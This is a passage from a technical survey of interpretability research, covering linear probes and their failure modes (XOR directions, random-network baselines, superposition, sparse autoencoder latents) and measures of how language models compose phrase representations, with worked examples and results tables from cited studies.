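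The dimension of a model's representations limits how many XORs can be readable at once. With $n$ features, there are about $2^n$ XORs of two or more features, and a theorem by Forster implies that making all of them linearly readable takes at least $2^{n/2}$ dimensions. Llama-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, so it could not make all the XORs of even 25 features linearly readable.

### A worked example with truth and negation

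XOR directions matter for probes meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. Suppose no training statement contains "not". Truth and the XOR of truth with "not" then have the same value on every training example, so the probe uses both directions. On statements with "not", the XOR direction gives the wrong answer.

A hidden state with three numbers is enough to show the effect. Let $a$ be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let $b$ be +1 for statements without "not" and −1 for those with it. The product $ab$ is −1 exactly when the two differ, so it encodes their XOR. The hidden state is

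$$h = (a,\; b,\; c\cdot ab)$$

where $c$ is the strength of the XOR relative to the two basic features. Training only on $b = +1$ leaves two points, $(1, 1, c)$ and $(-1, 1, -c)$. A maximum-margin probe places its boundary as far as possible from both, so its weights point along the difference between them, $w = (1, 0, c)$. Its score is

$$w \cdot h = a + c^2 ab = a(1 + c^2 b)$$

This gives $a(1+c^2)$ where $b = +1$ and $a(1-c^2)$ where $b = -1$. The table shows the score of a true statement, which should be positive.

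| XOR strength $c$ | Without "not" ($b=+1$) | With "not" ($b=-1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 2.44 | −0.44 |

At $c = 0.5$ the probe still gets every statement right, but with a smaller margin. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each of the three numbers gives an error rate of about 1.3% on statements without "not" and 9% on those with it. At $c = 1$ the probe does no better than chance, and at $c = 1.2$ it reverses the answer.

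Shah replied that basic features should be more salient than XORs, meaning that hidden states vary more along the directions of basic features. In the example, this means $c$ is well below 1. Marks's data support the idea. "Not" appeared along the direction of greatest variance and Alice along the third greatest, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards. The difference in salience would explain why probes often work on new data. Marks's truth probe transferred well from Alice's statements to Bob's, but less well from statements without "not" to statements with it.

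Shah and Marks disagreed about whether this is a new problem. Shah considered it an ordinary spurious correlation, since truth and the XOR coincide in the training data. Marks answered that researchers can control for a few known correlations but not for every feature that a model might combine with truth. Shah's description is right, and researchers can address the problem for any feature they know about by varying it in the training data. If training includes both values of $b$, the XOR direction helps on one half of the data and hurts on the other, so the maximum-margin weights become $(1, 0, 0)$ and the score is $a$ everywhere. In the colour grid, every colour occurs with eight objects, so mixtures of colour and object should largely cancel. Marks's worry still applies to any feature that stays constant, such as the language or subject of the sentences.

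### Read-outs from random networks

The probes on an untrained version of ELMo, which tagged parts of speech almost as well as those on the trained model, are an instance of a more general result. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain it with the theory of random features. A network with random weights computes many random functions of its input, and a linear probe computes a weighted sum of them. With enough functions to choose from, some weighted sum comes close to almost any smooth property of the input. For properties that the family of random functions can express, it is enough to have

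$$d \geq \frac{k K^2 R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}$$

random features. Here $k$ is the number of properties, $K$ is the largest value a random function can take, $R$ measures how complicated the properties are, $\epsilon$ is the permitted error and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. The proof writes each property as an average over infinitely many random functions, then replaces that average with a sample of $d$ of them, whose expected squared error is at most $K^2R^2/d$. Doubling the number of features therefore halves this bound, with no training at all.

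A probe can succeed on two very different kinds of representation. In one, which Kutluozen and colleagues call a linear world model, the chosen properties account for most of the variation in the vectors. In the other, the properties are readable but make up a small part of a much larger, curved structure. The probe does not measure this structure, but the model's behaviour on new combinations may depend on it.

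They propose three tests to tell these apart. Reverse predictivity runs the probe backwards, predicting the representation $f(x)$ from the properties $z(x)$:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - W z(x) - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E}f\rVert^2}$$

with $W$ and $\mu$ chosen for the best fit. Suppose that two properties each fill one coordinate of a vector and that 98 unrelated coordinates vary just as much. A probe recovers the properties perfectly, but the reverse score is only 2/100. No set of $r$ independent properties can score above the share of variance in the $r$ directions of greatest variance (the top principal components), so this share serves as a ceiling:

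$$C_r = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th component.

Spectral concentration measures whether the properties line up with these top components, giving each component equal weight:

$$\mathrm{SC} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} R^2(\text{component } i \text{ predicted from } z)$$

The third test is transfer: train the probe under one condition and test it under another, much as the cross-condition measure from neuroscience does.

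### What the tests found

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests on simulated data with two known properties. They compared random networks with networks trained to output the properties, with and without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The table gives the results for 1,024 features. For the transfer test, they trained the probe on points near the centre of the range and tested it on points further out.

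| Network | Probe $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Spectral concentration | Transfer $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, weight decay | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Trained, no weight decay | 1.000 | 0.786 | close to 1 | 0.996 |
| Random | 1.000 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.892 |

The probe cannot distinguish the three networks, but reverse predictivity clearly can. The other two tests separate trained from random networks better when there are fewer features. However, the network without weight decay loses a fifth of its reverse score and almost none of its transfer score, so a low reverse score does not mean that a read-out will fail on new data.

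They then tested vision transformers, which process image patches instead of text tokens. The test images are drawings of four people and two animals in two visual styles, an underwater scene and a Western. The probes predict 12 position coordinates. In each table cell, the first number is for the pretrained model and the second is for the same architecture with random weights. Transfer is the correlation between predicted and true positions for a probe trained on one style and tested on the other.

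| Model | Probe $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Spectral concentration | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3-B | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3-L | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT-B | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
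| CLIP-B | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Pretraining adds structure, since it raises reverse scores roughly tenfold, but the scores are still far from 1 and only about 25% to 40% of these models' ceilings. The larger DINOv3 models have higher probe scores than the small one but lower reverse scores. The benefit of pretraining is less clear for CLIP, whose random version transfers nearly as well as the trained one.

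On simpler images, an untrained network can get a better reverse score than a trained one. On dSprites, a set of plain shapes, the score was 0.09 for the pretrained DINOv3-B and 0.61 for the same network with random weights. Position and size account for much of the variation in such images, and a random network's output stays close to its input.

Kutluozen and colleagues also tested new combinations. They arranged two properties in a grid, trained probes on alternate cells, as on a checkerboard, and tested them on the rest. For the pretrained DINOv3-B, the score on held-out cells was 0.42 on dSprites, 0.95 on 3D Shapes and 0.85 on MPI3D, each within 0.01 of the ordinary probe score. The reverse scores were 0.09, 0.11 and 0.19. The probes therefore extended to new combinations even though the properties made up a small part of the representation, which is evidence against using reverse predictivity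 to forecast failures on new combinations. An untrained version of DINOv3-B, with random weights, scored 0.96 on the held-out cells of 3D Shapes, compared with 0.95 for the trained one. Success on held-out combinations is therefore evidence of learning only if an untrained network does worse.

The failure was clearer when an image contained two objects. For drawings of a single face, the probe's $R^2$ on the pretrained model was 0.92 over 15 properties. For drawings with two faces in any position, it stayed below about 0.45 for every property, although the probe only had to predict the left face's properties first and the right face's second. Detecting an attribute is evidently much easier than assigning it to the right object.

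Kutluozen and colleagues suggest applying the same tests to language models. Scores from language models will need careful interpretation, because a single concept such as "red" probably accounts for a tiny share of a hidden state's variance even if the model represents it well.

### Labels that coincide with the dataset

A probe can also succeed by detecting something other than the intended concept. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave 250 questions from each of three benchmarks to Qwen3-14B. They used LogiQA 2.0 for deductive reasoning, ARC-Challenge for inductive reasoning and αNLI for abductive reasoning (finding the best explanation). A linear probe on layer 32 of 40 predicted the assigned reasoning type with 100% accuracy.

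But the examples of each reasoning type came from a single benchmark, so the labels for reasoning type and for benchmark were identical. The probe could have used differences between the benchmarks in subject, wording, or number of answer options, since αNLI offers two and the others offer four. Leaving out αNLI removed the difference in the number of options, but accuracy remained nearly perfect.

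To isolate the effect of format, Sahoo and colleagues used linear regression to remove the part of the hidden states that was predictable from the benchmark, the number of options and the answer length. Probe accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the whole separation.

That goes too far. Each reasoning type coincides with one benchmark, so regressing out the benchmark also removes any average difference between the reasoning types. Accuracy would have dropped to about chance even if the model represented them clearly. Sahoo and colleagues accept that the regression may remove genuine signal. The obvious alternative is to regress out only the number of options and the length, which they leave for future work. Their control for option count is also puzzling, because they report 33.3% accuracy, while a classifier given only the number of options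 should get 66.7% by recognising αNLI and guessing between the other two.

Two further tests were inconclusive. Sahoo and colleagues compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types, and the intended type's description was the closest match in 42.5% of cases. They also shifted the model's hidden states along the direction from one type to another. This did not work significantly better than shifting them in random directions ($p = 0.286$), but the test used at most 15 questions.

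We cannot tell from this dataset whether the probe detects reasoning or format. Researchers could test this by writing all three types of question in the same set of formats, training a probe for question type on some combinations of type and format, and testing it on the rest.

### More concepts than dimensions

Even with perfect data and no XOR directions, a linear probe can fail because of superposition, which means the model encodes more concepts than its hidden state has dimensions. The hidden state is still a sum of one vector per active concept, $y = Wz$, where the columns of $W$ are the concepts' directions and $z$ contains their strengths. But the directions can't all be at right angles, so they interfere with each other.

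In a two-dimensional example, three concepts have directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.8, -0.6)$, and at most two are active at once. The training data leave out the combination of concepts 1 and 3.

| Active concepts | Vector | In training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | yes |
| 2 | (0, 1) | yes |
| 3 | (−0.8, −0.6) | yes |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1) | yes |
| 2 and 3 | (−0.8, 0.4) | yes |
| 1 and 3 | (0.2, −0.6) | no |

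A maximum-margin probe for concept 1 learns to check whether the first number exceeds 0.5, which is right for every training example. In the new combination, concept 3 cancels most of concept 1's contribution to the first number, leaving 0.2, so the probe misses concept 1. We can still recover both concepts if we know the three directions, because the only way to get $(0.2, -0.6)$ from one or two concepts with positive strengths is to add concepts 1 and 3, each at strength 1.

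This search is called sparse inference, and Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that superposition makes it necessary. For each hidden state, an algorithm such as FISTA looks for strengths $h$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - Wh\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction of the hidden state, and the second favours solutions with few active concepts. With $d_z$ concepts, $k$ of them active, sparse inference needs on the order of $k\log(d_z/k)$ dimensions, while a linear read-out needs on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(d_z/k)$. Ignoring constant factors, a million concepts with 100 active at once would require roughly 920 dimensions for sparse inference and 20,000 for a linear read-out. A typical hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, which lies between the two.

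Researchers usually find concept directions in language models with sparse autoencoders. These small networks learn to rebuild each hidden state from a few active units, called latents, each with its own direction. An encoder estimates how strongly each latent is active in a single pass, without searching for the best values for each input. An encoder trained on familiar combinations may therefore make errors on new ones.

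Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 50 to 10,000 concepts. During training, concept 1 occurred only alongside concepts from one half of the list, and in the test only alongside those from the other half. The task was to decide whether concept 1's strength exceeded 0.5. FISTA with the true directions got about 97% right at every size. When it learned the directions from the data, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but with many more concepts it did worse than the probe. Autoencoder latents had no consistent advantage over the raw vectors at any size.

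The autoencoders' main fault was the directions they learned. Replacing an autoencoder's encoder with FISTA while keeping its directions brought little improvement. With 5,000 concepts, the directions learned by either method had a cosine of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones. The title's advice to stop probing therefore holds only where one can learn good directions, and neither method learned them at large scale. A language model has no list of true directions to check against, so it would be hard to know whether the learned ones are good.

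The methods' scores are much closer together on real models. In the corrected version of the paper, FISTA with learned directions averaged 95.79% on eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, against 95.62% for a linear probe and 94.63% for an autoencoder. None of these tasks tested held-out combinations of known concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public natural-language benchmark that does. Whether superposition causes probes to fail on new combinations in language models is therefore still untested.

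### Autoencoder latents that change in combination

The training objective can give an autoencoder directions that are unsuitable for new combinations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six latents, one per colour and one per shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one can learn nine, one per pair, and use only the "blue square" latent. Training penalises active latents, so it favours the second solution. The researchers found signs of this in real models, where one latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

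This difference determines whether a probe passes a held-out test. Suppose a probe for blue reads the latents, and its training data include blue squares and blue circles but no blue triangles. With six latents, one for each color and each shape, the probe learns to use the blue latent, which is also active for a blue triangle. With nine, one for each combination, a blue triangle activates a latent that was never active for a blue example in training, so the probe has not learned to associate it with blue.

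If latents did combine like colours and shapes in the six-latent case, adding a compatible adjective to a noun would add latents and remove none. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns, putting up to five adjectives before each, as in "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". They always compared the latents at the noun and measured the share that disappeared:

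$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{|\,\text{active for the bare noun but not with adjectives}\,|}{|\,\text{active for the bare noun}\,|}$$

The loss was typically between 20% and 60%, and it grew with the number of adjectives. In an artificial model whose vectors were sums of 70 known features, wide enough autoencoders behaved almost as expected, so the method can produce stable latents when the data have that structure.

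Interference between overlapping directions seems too weak to explain the size of the loss. A specific latent could also be taking over from a general one, but autoencoders designed to reduce this effect showed much the same pattern. Many of the lost latents had been active at the same noun in earlier layers, up to about 60% in the middle of the network. At the layer where these latents disappeared, about 80% had an input close to zero rather than a strongly negative one, so the model had mostly stopped activating them instead of suppressing them.

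Counting latents as either on or off exaggerates the change, because a small drop is enough for a weakly active latent to count as lost. Even so, if a read-out identifies "shovel" by the latents active for the bare noun, many of those latents may be inactive at "yellow shovel". It is safer to fit the read-out on the noun with several adjectives and test it with other adjectives.

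## Predicting the vector of a phrase from the vectors of its parts

The read-outs described so far recover information about a phrase's parts from its hidden state, such as the colour in "red cube". We can also do the reverse and try to predict the phrase's hidden state from vectors for "red" and "cube". If a function fitted on some phrases also predicts the vectors of others, the model builds those vectors in a regular way, and we can estimate its vector for a new phrase without running the model on that phrase.

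Predicting a phrase's vector from the vectors of its parts is informative only if the function used is simple. By the usual definition, a phrase is compositional if its structure and the meanings of its parts determine its meaning. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong et al., 2024) points out that this definition allows any function, including a table that lists a separate meaning for each phrase, so even "kicked the bucket" would count as compositional. To rule out such tables, researchers choose a restricted type of function in advance and test it on phrases that weren't used to fit it.

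### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, turned this idea into a general measure, tree reconstruction error (TRE). The researcher supplies a tree $d$ for each input $x$, showing how it divides into parts, and chooses a distance $\delta$ and a composition function such as addition. The method then looks for one vector $\eta$ per part so that the composed vectors $\hat f_\eta(d)$ come as close as possible to the model's actual vectors $f(x)$:

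$$\eta^* = \arg\min_\eta \sum_i \delta\big(f(x_i), \hat f_\eta(d_i)\big), \qquad \mathrm{TRE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta\big(f(x_i), \hat f_{\eta^*}(d_i)\big)$$

With addition, the composed vector for "red cube" is $\eta_{\text{red}} + \eta_{\text{cube}}$. Suppose a model represents each phrase by a single number: 5 for "red cube", 4 for "red ball", 3 for "blue cube" and 2 for "blue ball". Setting red to 2, blue to 0, cube to 3 and ball to 2 reproduces all four, so the error is zero and the grid has linear factorisation. If "blue ball" were 6 instead, the best least-squares fit would be off by 1 on every phrase, so the error on a single phrase doesn't always show whether that phrase is the irregular one.

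Andreas applied the measure to two-word phrases, using vectors from an older method that gives each word or phrase one fixed vector. Phrases that people rated as less compositional tended to have larger errors (the rank correlation between error and rating was −0.34). The errors were among the smallest for "application form" and "polo shirt" and among the largest for "lip service" and "nest egg".

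In a second experiment, Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks in which a speaker described two objects in a short code and a listener had to reconstruct them. Codes with a lower TRE had a smaller gap between training and test performance ($r = 0.50$), but they also tended to perform worse overall ($r = 0.57$ between TRE and reward). Many low-TRE codes were trivial, such as one that sends the same message for everything. Addition fits a constant code perfectly, so a low TRE is informative only if the vectors also distinguish the phrases.

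Elmoznino and colleagues propose a ratio that penalises both trivial codes and tables:

$$C = \frac{K(Z)}{K(f) + K(Z \mid W, f)}$$

$K(Z)$ is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs all the vectors $Z$, and $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest description of the composition function. The last term is the length of the corrections that turn the function's predictions for the phrases $W$ into the exact vectors. A constant code has a small numerator and a table of separate meanings has a large $K(f)$, so both score low. Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, and most studies use simpler scores.

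### The candidate functions

Let $u$ and $v$ be the vectors of the first and second part, and $\hat w$ the predicted vector of the phrase.

| Function | Formula | What the fitting sets |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\hat w = u + v$ | Nothing |
| Weighted sum | $\hat w = \alpha u + \beta v$ | Two numbers |
| Elementwise product | $\hat w = u \circ v$ | Nothing |
| Dilation | $\hat w = (u \cdot u)\,v + (\lambda - 1)(u \cdot v)\,u$ | One number, which stretches $v$ along $u$ |
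| Linear map of both parts | $\hat w = Au + Bv + c$ | Two matrices and a constant vector |
| Small network | $\hat w = \mathrm{MLP}([u; v])$ | All the network's weights |

The sum gives "houseboat" and "boathouse" the same vector, but a weighted sum or a linear map can give them different vectors. The product loses the signs of the coordinates. If both parts and the phrase have the vector $(1, -1)$, the product is $(1, 1)$, which is at right angles to the correct vector.

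The functions also differ greatly in how much they can memorise. For vectors of 768 numbers, the linear map uses 1,536 weights to predict each coordinate. With fewer than 1,536 phrases, it can usually fit all of them exactly, whatever their vectors are, so its score is meaningful only on held-out phrases. A weighted sum has only two adjustable numbers, so it can memorise very little.

### What counts as a good score

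Most studies measure the cosine between the predicted and actual vectors. This cosine can be high even when the prediction is wrong, because the hidden states of a language model tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. Suppose every hidden state is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and an individual vector of length 1, with all these vectors at right angles to one another. Any two hidden states then have a cosine of 0.9, so even a prediction for the wrong phrase scores 0.9.

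Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, measured the size of this effect. They used 2,458 sentences from dialogues with digital assistants, each labelled with three or four concepts such as location or film genre. They averaged the sentence vectors for each of the 90 combinations of concepts. They then left out each combination in turn, fitted one vector per concept to the rest, and predicted the missing average by adding the vectors for its concepts. For a baseline, they shuffled the labels and repeated the procedure 100 times. The retrieval column shows how often the right combination was among the five nearest to the prediction.

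| Model | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled labels | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before training | 0.988 | 0.988 | 44% |
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 59% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.775 | 0.494 | 57% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.936 | 0.815 | 52% |

The untrained network has the highest cosine, but shuffling the labels does not change it. Llama's cosine is much higher than SBERT's but exceeds its shuffled baseline by less than SBERT's does.

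Retrieval is a better score than cosine similarity, because a vector that resembles every phrase equally doesn't pick out the right one, but it isn't sufficient on its own. Guo and colleagues conclude from the cosines that the untrained model's vectors do not capture relations between concepts, yet retrieval with those vectors succeeded 44% of the time, against about 6% by chance. BERT scored the same 44% after a million training steps. A random network evidently preserves enough information about a sentence's words for addition to work, so this test needs an untrained baseline, just as probes do.

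The choice of score can also change how performance appears to vary across layers. In SBERT, the cosine fell from 0.941 at layer 5 to 0.776 at layer 6, the last layer, which Guo and colleagues describe as an abrupt drop in compositional generalisation. But the shuffled baseline fell further, from 0.827 to 0.487, so the gap between the two grew from 0.11 to 0.29. Retrieval fell only from 62% to 59%.

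Another baseline is to use the vector of one part as the prediction for the whole phrase. The vector for "red cube" probably resembles the one for "cube" whatever the model does with "red". A composition function should therefore predict the phrase vector better than the noun's vector does, and retrieval tests should include "blue cube" and "green cube" among the candidates.

### Phrases from a treebank

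In *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, Liu and Neubig (2022) ran the first large test of this kind on transformers. They took 823,000 English phrases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of texts with hand-annotated grammar, and used the annotation to split each phrase into a left and a right part. They then extracted vectors from the last layer of BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, either at a single token or averaged over all tokens.

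They corrected for anisotropy by dividing the distance between the predicted and actual vectors by the distance between the predicted vector and that of a random phrase. A ratio of 0 means the prediction is perfect, and a ratio of 1 means it is no closer to the actual vector than to the random phrase's vector. The table gives the ratios for the averaged vectors.

| Function | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-2 |
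|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left part alone | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Right part alone | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Sum | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Weighted sum | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Weighted sum plus a constant | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Small network | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The correction matters a great deal. With single-token vectors from DeBERTa, the weighted sum plus a constant had a raw cosine of 0.9997 but a ratio of 0.94.

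Liu and Neubig conclude that the weighted sum plus a constant is the best of these functions overall, and that phrase vectors have a fairly predictable structure. But copying the right part does nearly as well, especially for BERT, probably because their way of dividing phrases usually puts most of the words in the right part. For example, the left part may be just "he" and the right part the rest of the phrase. An average over the whole phrase then consists mainly of the right part's tokens, so most of the success probably comes from this overlap rather than from composition.

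Liu and Neubig also tested whether the fit matched human judgements. In earlier datasets, people rated common phrases as more compositional, so a model could match the ratings by tracking frequency. This problem applies to the ratings behind Andreas's correlation of −0.34. To avoid it, they paired each idiom with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency, such as "devil's advocate" with "baker's town". Three people rated about 1,000 phrases.

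Human ratings agreed poorly with how well the function predicted a phrase, with correlations from −0.05 to 0.19. The best score for picking the idiom from a matched pair was 60%, where chance is 50%. Liu and Neubig take this as a sign that language models may not distinguish compositional phrases from idioms accurately. They may be right, but the measure is also suspect. On the treebank phrases, its correlation with phrase length was between 0.71 and 0.79 for the averaged vectors of three models, so it seems to reflect length much more than meaning.

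### Compound words

Two-word compounds avoid the problem of unequal parts. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) used 8,956 of them, such as "bookstore" and "hotdog", to test BERT and three commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. The table shows the average cosine between predicted and actual vectors.

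| Function | Google | Mistral | OpenAI | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Product | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.61 |
| Dilation | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Linear map | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

The linear map does best, followed closely by the sum. The weighted sum (omitted here) is almost identical to the sum. BERT again has the highest cosines, but this is misleading because even random compounds have very similar vectors in BERT. Nagar and colleagues compared the cosines with those between random pairs of compounds, using a measure of difference that runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1. For the sum, the difference was about 0.82 in the commercial models but 0.29 in BERT.

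Random pairs are an easy baseline to beat, since "bookstore" and "seashell" have no part in common. A second experiment, with pairs of common adjectives and nouns, was stricter and gives better evidence that addition captures something about the combination. In the Google and Mistral models, the sum of "red" and "ball" was closer to "red ball" than either word alone or the paraphrase "ball is red-colored" was, and only "red-colored ball" was closer than the sum.

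Nagar and colleagues also made 10,000 new compounds, such as "zoodough" and "hemnut". In the Mistral model, the sum predicted these slightly better than real compounds (0.862 against 0.854). That makes sense, because a real compound such as "hotdog" can have an established meaning of its own. They infer that compositionality comes from the models' architecture rather than their training, but this doesn't follow, because the models had already learned from a vast number of other phrases. Only a test on an untrained model could distinguish the two explanations.

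These results also concern vectors designed to compare texts, which may be more regular than the hidden states of a model that generates text. For words split into pieces, Peng and colleagues found that adding the vectors of separately processed pieces approximated the word's vector well in Gemma 2 but poorly in Llama 3, so a good fit in one family of models is weak evidence about another.

### Why addition should fail for "fake gun"

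A red cube is a cube, but a fake gun is not a gun in the same sense. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025), in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, use people's answers to questions like "Is a counterfeit scarf still a scarf?" for 798 adjective-noun pairs. The answers depend on the noun as well as the adjective. Adding "counterfeit" or "false" often means that the noun no longer applies, but people consider a counterfeit watch still a watch and a false rumour still a rumour. "Homemade" usually leaves the noun's meaning intact, but a homemade cat is presumably not a cat.

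A sum can't represent this kind of effect properly, because it shifts every noun by the same vector for "fake". The linear map has the same limitation, since the term $Au$ is the same whichever noun follows. "Fake" ought to remove "can shoot" from guns and "made from animal skin" from leather. One solution, which Baroni and Zamparelli proposed in 2010, is to give each adjective its own matrix:

$$\hat w = M_{\text{fake}}\, v$$

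The change then depends on what the noun's vector contains. Dilation and the small network also let the two parts interact.

The cosine can be high despite this failure. Suppose 100 coordinates, each 1 or −1, describe an object, and the sum gets 99 of them right for "fake gun". The cosine is 0.98 even if the wrong coordinate is the one for "can shoot". Training a probe for that property and applying it to both the predicted and the actual vector would be more informative.

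Language models seem to handle many of these phrases. In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024), Llama 3 70B Instruct answered the same questions, including questions about 180 word pairs that never occur in a large web corpus. For these pairs, its distribution of answers diverged from people's by 0.17, where 0 means identical. Ross and colleagues also built a program that answers by analogy with similar known pairs, and it diverged by 0.25. They conclude that Llama probably combines the meanings of the two words. The evidence is moderate, because the program knew only 279 pairs and the web corpus is a stand-in for Llama's undisclosed training data. The study also tested only the model's answers, so it doesn't show whether the hidden state at "scarf" already contains the combined meaning.

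No simple function should predict an idiom's vector from the vectors of its parts. If one predicted the vector of "gravy train" perfectly, that vector would probably be missing the idiom's meaning. A perfect average score is therefore the wrong target for a set of phrases that includes idioms. Predictions should be close for regular phrases and poor for idioms, but Liu and Neubig looked for this pattern and did not find it.

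### Comparing hidden states with answers

In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026), Dhar, Peng and Søgaard compared what models answer about adjective-noun phrases with what their hidden states contain. They used three tasks:

- AddOne asks whether adding an adjective preserves an inference. Setting a new record implies setting a record, but the arrest of an alleged thief does not imply the arrest of a thief.
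- PLANE asks whether an adjective carries over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- CompComb asks which of two words is closer in meaning to a noun, such as "trenchcoat" or "turncoat" for "coat". It has only 45 items.

They tested four model families, each with a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a larger version. The quality of the models' answers varied erratically. On AddOne, Llama 2 7B had an F1 score of 78.0, while its instruction-tuned version scored 18.0. On CompComb, the 7B version of CodeLlama was right 95.6% of the time, while Llama 2 13B was right 45.9% of the time. By contrast, linear classifiers trained on hidden states for the first two tasks were consistently above chance, typically doing best in the middle layers. Cosine comparisons for CompComb, which check whether the vector for "coat" is closer to that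 for "trenchcoat" than to that for "turncoat", were also consistently above chance. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode compositional information but often fail to use it.

Some models' scores may simply reflect difficulty answering in the required format. On PLANE, five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33, the weighted F1 score for giving the same answer to every question when the two answers are equally common. On AddOne, three models all scored 78.49. The classifiers also had the advantage of learning from labelled examples of the task. And since the comparison was with a random baseline, a classifier could have succeeded on AddOne by recognising adjectives such as "alleged". Testing it on adjectives absent from its training data would show whether it had learned more than that. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no causal evidence linking the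 hidden states to the answers.

### Homomorphism error

If a model composes phrases regularly, it should also do better on new combinations. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, tested this directly. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves operations, so that combining two things and then mapping the result gives the same answer as mapping each and then combining. Their measure, homomorphism error, is the average departure from this at layer $\ell$:

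$$\mathrm{HE}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(a,\,b)} \mathrm{MSE}\Big(h_\ell(ab),\; g_\ell\big(h_\ell(a),\, h_\ell(b)\big)\Big)$$

The sum runs over $N$ pairs of expressions $a$ and $b$ that combine into $ab$. The vector $h_\ell(a)$ represents $a$ at layer $\ell$, $g_\ell$ is a learned composition function and MSE is the mean squared error. This measure is close to tree reconstruction error, except that the parts' vectors come from the model. An and Du average the error over three types of $g_\ell$: a linear function, a bilinear function (which multiplies the parts' coordinates together) and a small network.

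One study trained small transformers from scratch on commands like those in SCAN, such as "jump twice" and "look then walk". It measured the error separately for modifiers ("twice", "thrice") and for connectors ("then"). In most experiments, the training commands contained up to two actions and the test commands contained 5 to 12, so those experiments tested longer commands rather than new pairings.

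Changing the number of layers from 1 to 10 had little effect on error or accuracy. Models trained only on single actions had lower accuracy and a higher modifier error (0.015 to 0.018) than models trained on commands with two or more actions (0.005 to 0.007).

The main experiment inserted up to 15 meaningless words, such as "foo", into the training commands. As their number rose, test accuracy fell from about 47% to 42% and modifier error rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. A curve fitted to the modifier errors accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.73$). The connector error stayed roughly constant, so only the modifier error helped predict accuracy. This result is limited because accuracy varied by only about five points and the added words could have caused both changes independently.

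An and Du then added the modifier error to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{HE}_2^{\text{mod}} + \mathrm{HE}_4^{\text{mod}}\big)$$

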